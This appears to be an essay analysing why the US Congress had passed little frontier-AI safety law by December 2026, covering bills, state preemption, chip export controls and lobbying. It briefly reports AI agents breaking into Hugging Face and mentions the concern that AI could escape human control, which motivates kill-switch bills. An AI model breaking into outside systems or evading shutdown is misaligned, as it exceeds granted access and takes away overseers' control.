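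On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

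LegisLetter's *AI regulation* lists 34 House cosponsors for Beyer's GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel the order, and five for Brian Schatz's Senate version. The Kill Switch Act had 12 cosponsors in October. More members cosponsored a bill about who may regulate AI than one about how to shut down a dangerous system, perhaps because they can defend state laws without taking a position on whether AI could escape human control.

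The dispute continued after Obernolte and Trahan's two 2026 proposals. In late November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had contested every federal preemption move since Trump's order, was still arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Whether the parties moved apart in 2026

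The parties probably moved apart during 2026 on how urgently Congress should regulate AI. By mid-September Democrats were coming to agree that it should act quickly, although they had no common plan, while Trump and Johnson resisted new rules. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) thought agreement on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year and would probably remain so until early 2029, whoever controlled Congress. The signatures on the Kill Switch Act fit this account. Trump called the danger a hoax on September 14. Luna signed the bill the next day, but no other Republican had followed her by late October.

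But many Republicans also became more concerned, including Cruz, John Thune and John Kennedy, who all worked on AI safety bills. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". The gap between the parties seems to have grown because Democrats moved further and faster in the same direction.

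The scores don't show a steady decline in cooperation either. The safety caucus's members in November were more evenly split between the parties than the Kill Switch Act's supporters in October, though joining a caucus is a much smaller commitment than backing a bill. Members of both parties also kept starting smaller projects together. In September, Subramanyam and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, partly to begin work on a federal framework for regulating AI, Solender reported.

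Some of the gap may come from which party held power. In 2026 Democrats could demand immediate action without having to deliver it, while Republican leaders had to defend the schedule they controlled. For a similar reason, Rudra and colleagues tested whether a member's questions reveal majority or minority status as well as party. On AI policy, evidence from 2026 alone can't separate the effect of party from the effect of holding power. If Democrats' calls for quick action fade once they set the agenda in January 2027, minority status probably contributed to them.

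## What Congress has proposed and what it has enacted

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring any company to test a frontier model, report a dangerous incident or keep the ability to switch a model off. Members have written bills that would impose each of these requirements, and the table below lists the main ones. It leaves out Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 licensing framework, the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft and the SAFE AI Act outline, because none of them had become a bill with public text. "Introduced" means Steptoe's tracker showed no further action as of August 3, 2026.

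| Bill | Sponsors | Date | Central provision | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune, Klobuchar | November 2023 | Risk assessments for high-stakes AI | Approved by Senate Commerce in July 2024; expired January 2025 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney and four others | December 2024 | Government review of models that could help with weapons | Introduced; expired January 2025 |
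| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley, Obernolte | May 2025 | Protection for workers who report dangers | Introduced |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | September 2025 | Energy Department testing | Referred to Senate Commerce, September 29, 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin, Hawley | September 2025 | A federal right to sue over harm from AI | Introduced |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | March 2026 | A freeze on data center construction | Introduced |
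| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran | June 2026 | Incident reports within seven days | Introduced |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Latta, Whitesides, Schiff, Banks | July 2026 | An antitrust exemption for work on AI risks | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | July 2026 | Ability to shut a system down | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | July 2026 | Safety plans, audits and emergency orders | Referred to two House committees, July 23, 2026 |
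| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | September 2026 | A built-in shutdown mechanism | Blocked by Paul |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner | September 2026 | 45 days of government access before release | Blocked by Cruz |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | September 2026 | A ban, and a pause on advanced AI | Unveiled September 23, 2026 |

The oldest bill got furthest, since it is the only one that a committee approved. None has had a recorded vote in either chamber.

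The antitrust bill, unlike the others, would remove a legal obstacle for companies. Competitors could share information about AI security risks, and could agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model if they gave written notice first. A company that fears losing customers by delaying a release might delay if its rivals did too. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks lead the Senate version. The bill wouldn't require any company to delay, and Hawley opposes letting these companies coordinate at all.

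### How many AI bills become law

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, and that Congress had enacted fewer than 30 by May 2025. A low enactment rate is normal, since Congress usually enacts only a few percent of all the bills its members introduce. It is more significant that none of the enacted laws gave the government broad power to regulate AI.

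Totals for a single Congress depend heavily on what people count. The Federal Bar Association cites a tally of 22 bills on the use of AI as of mid-June 2025, one of which had become law. Steptoe's selective tracker for the 119th Congress lists nearly 40 bills in its section on AI developers and deployers alone. By August 2026, only one of those, a package on children's online safety, had passed either chamber. Across the whole tracker, Steptoe marks only the Take It Down Act as enacted.

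Such counts miss bills that pass as part of other bills. Steptoe still listed the FIGHT China Act, which limits American investment in Chinese AI and other technology, as introduced. But Congress had included it in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). Nearly half of the AI laws that the Congressional Research Service counted were provisions of defense or spending acts.

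### What has become law

The defense acts contain most of what Congress has enacted on catastrophic AI risk or on subjects close to it:

- The act for fiscal year 2021 set up a national office to coordinate AI research and an advisory committee, which produced more than 30 reports between 2022 and 2024.
- The act for 2023 ordered the reports on global catastrophic risk. It also told federal agencies, except the Pentagon, to keep lists of how they use AI.
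- The act for 2025 declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action when a president decides to use nuclear weapons.
- The act for 2026 created the Pentagon's committee on AGI. It also covered how military and intelligence agencies assess the AI they use, Tech Policy Press reported, and ordered the Pentagon to protect its AI systems from tampering.

These provisions apply to the government and to companies that sell to it. The AGI committee might warn the Pentagon that a dangerous system was coming, but it couldn't stop a company from building one. The Pentagon's security rules could have a wider effect if developers adopted them for all their models to avoid maintaining two security systems.

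Congress has done more about other harms from AI. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of the AI-made images sue. Members can meet the victims of these images, and a court can easily check whether a platform removed one within 48 hours. A law against catastrophe is harder to write and easier to put off because it has to rely on predictions of harm.

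### Chip controls in the 2027 defense bill

The legislation most likely to pass soon concerns China's access to chips. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three export-control bills to the defense act for fiscal year 2027. He had not signaled support for them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only Scott's approval. Congress had not yet passed the combined bill.

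The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licenses for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those made by the Dutch company ASML, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules.

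Together, the bills would make it harder for Chinese developers to buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture advanced chips. They would not stop downloads of open American models, and they would not by themselves make American AI safer.

### Leaders and committees

Speaker Johnson's control of the floor mattered in September 2026. He told CNN that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties but did not get a vote.

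But congressional leaders have also tried and failed to pass AI legislation. Axios (2024) reported that Johnson and Schumer worked in late 2024 on a package of AI measures to attach to a must-pass bill, but the deal fell through. Few AI provisions made it into that year's defense act. The two leaders controlled the House and Senate floors, so a lack of floor time can't explain the failure.

Rivalry between committees is an even weaker explanation. AI falls under more than two dozen committees, and the FRONTIER Act went to two of them on its first day. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to only one committee and made no progress there. After Marsha Blackburn cosponsored the bill in March 2026, Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that she might have enough influence to get it considered, because she chairs a subcommittee of Senate Commerce. Three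 months later, Legisletter still showed no action on the bill.

The chip bills, by contrast, advanced even though several committees had jurisdiction over them, apparently because the chairs wanted the same result. House Foreign Affairs had approved versions of all three by July 2026, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). The Senate's defense negotiators and its Banking chairman later agreed to them.

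### The president and the states

Trump's opposition made the September 2026 talks much harder. Faisal reported that the White House had also backed Nvidia's 2025 effort to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill, and the act was left out.

Joe Biden's administration emphasized AI safety, but Congress enacted neither licensing nor the Romney bill while he was in office. Republicans controlled the House for his last two years, which suggests that the president's view matters most when Congress is already close to agreement. Congress was far from agreement in 2023 but close to it in September 2026.

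The dispute over state AI laws has stopped more than one deal. It divided the Senate negotiators, and the FRONTIER Act lost support from safety groups because of it. Supporters of overriding state AI laws could not get an override into even the must-pass defense act of December 2025.

The dispute over state AI laws probably explains why broad national standards have failed, since both sides want something large from them, but not why Congress has neglected small bills. Grassley's whistleblower bill would not make states give up their AI safety laws, and it still hasn't advanced.

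### Industry money

The GAIN AI Act is also the best evidence that money influences Congress. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang said he did not recall the remark Banks was asking about.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying again in September 2026, this time against the new chip provisions. By December congressional leaders had agreed to include them. Lobbying money may have failed to stop the provisions, or Nvidia may have dropped its opposition, since Banks said Huang was now "for it". Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to lose than a year earlier. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*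 (Reuters, 2026) points to another cause, a scandal that made opposing the controls more embarrassing.

OpenAI's lobbying is a clearer counterexample to the theory that Congress does whatever AI companies pay for. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Congress passed no such legislation. OpenAI wanted rules that suited it, so its request doesn't prove that the whole industry wanted regulation.

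Campaign money also comes from both sides. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The effect of this money is hard to measure because members who were never targeted may quietly drop the subject of AI after seeing a colleague face a costly campaign over it.

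### How high members rank the issue

Mark Warner said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", Stanciuc reported. In the week after Jacob Coxon's warning, John Barrasso said he did not expect a vote because of other legislative priorities, according to Roll Call. Members can easily sponsor a bill or call for urgent action, so they can make dozens of such calls even if most of them rank AI fifth or tenth among their priorities.

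Neglect can't be the only explanation, because some powerful members did give the subject a lot of time. Schumer ran nine forums, and Thune and Klobuchar have worked on AI bills since 2023. Bill Foster said that AI is consistently among the top issues his voters raise.

The concessions members refuse to make may show their priorities better than how often they speak. In the September talks, Republicans wanted to limit state laws and Democrats wanted to keep strong state laws. If either side had thought a catastrophe was likely within a few years, it should have been willing to concede a lot to get federal testing. But a Democrat who expected Trump's Commerce Department to enforce the rules weakly could reasonably have seen state laws as better protection.

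The low-priority explanation seems strongest for small bills, and the state-law and presidential explanations seem strongest for large ones. The obstacles also compound, because a regulatory bill usually needs the support of a House chair, the Speaker, a Senate chair, 60 senators and the president. If each had a 70 percent chance of agreeing, independently, the bill would have about a 17 percent chance of passing. If one of them were certain to agree, that would rise only to about 24 percent. Real decisions aren't independent, since members of a party influence one another, but the example shows how a bill can fail even when nobody is determined to stop it.

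### Whether delay is reasonable

Some opponents of new laws argue that Congress is right to wait. According to the Congressional Research Service, they say that good rules are hard to write for a broad technology that changes quickly, that agencies can use the powers they already have, and that early rules could burden small companies and discourage experiments that would make AI safer. Early rules, such as a fixed computing threshold, can also stay in force after the facts behind them have changed.

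The same report quotes a reply from Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, which in 2024 called regulation "both urgently needed and unpredictable". The center accepted that bad rules could be counterproductive, but argued that governments can't wait for complete information, because by the time they have it, it may be too late to prevent an existential risk.

Waiting makes sense when people will learn a lot in the meantime and can still correct whatever goes wrong. That is a good argument against a permanent ban or a detailed licensing code, but not against incident reports and government tests, which would produce the knowledge Congress is waiting for. In June 2025, Jack Clark hoped that experts would agree on tests within a year. By June 2026, no law required companies to take part in such tests. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

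Some duties, such as reporting the theft of a model's weights to the government, don't depend on unsettled scientific questions like how to align a superintelligence. Where Congress fears locking in a mistake, it can set an end date, as Hawley and Blumenthal did by making their testing program expire after seven years.
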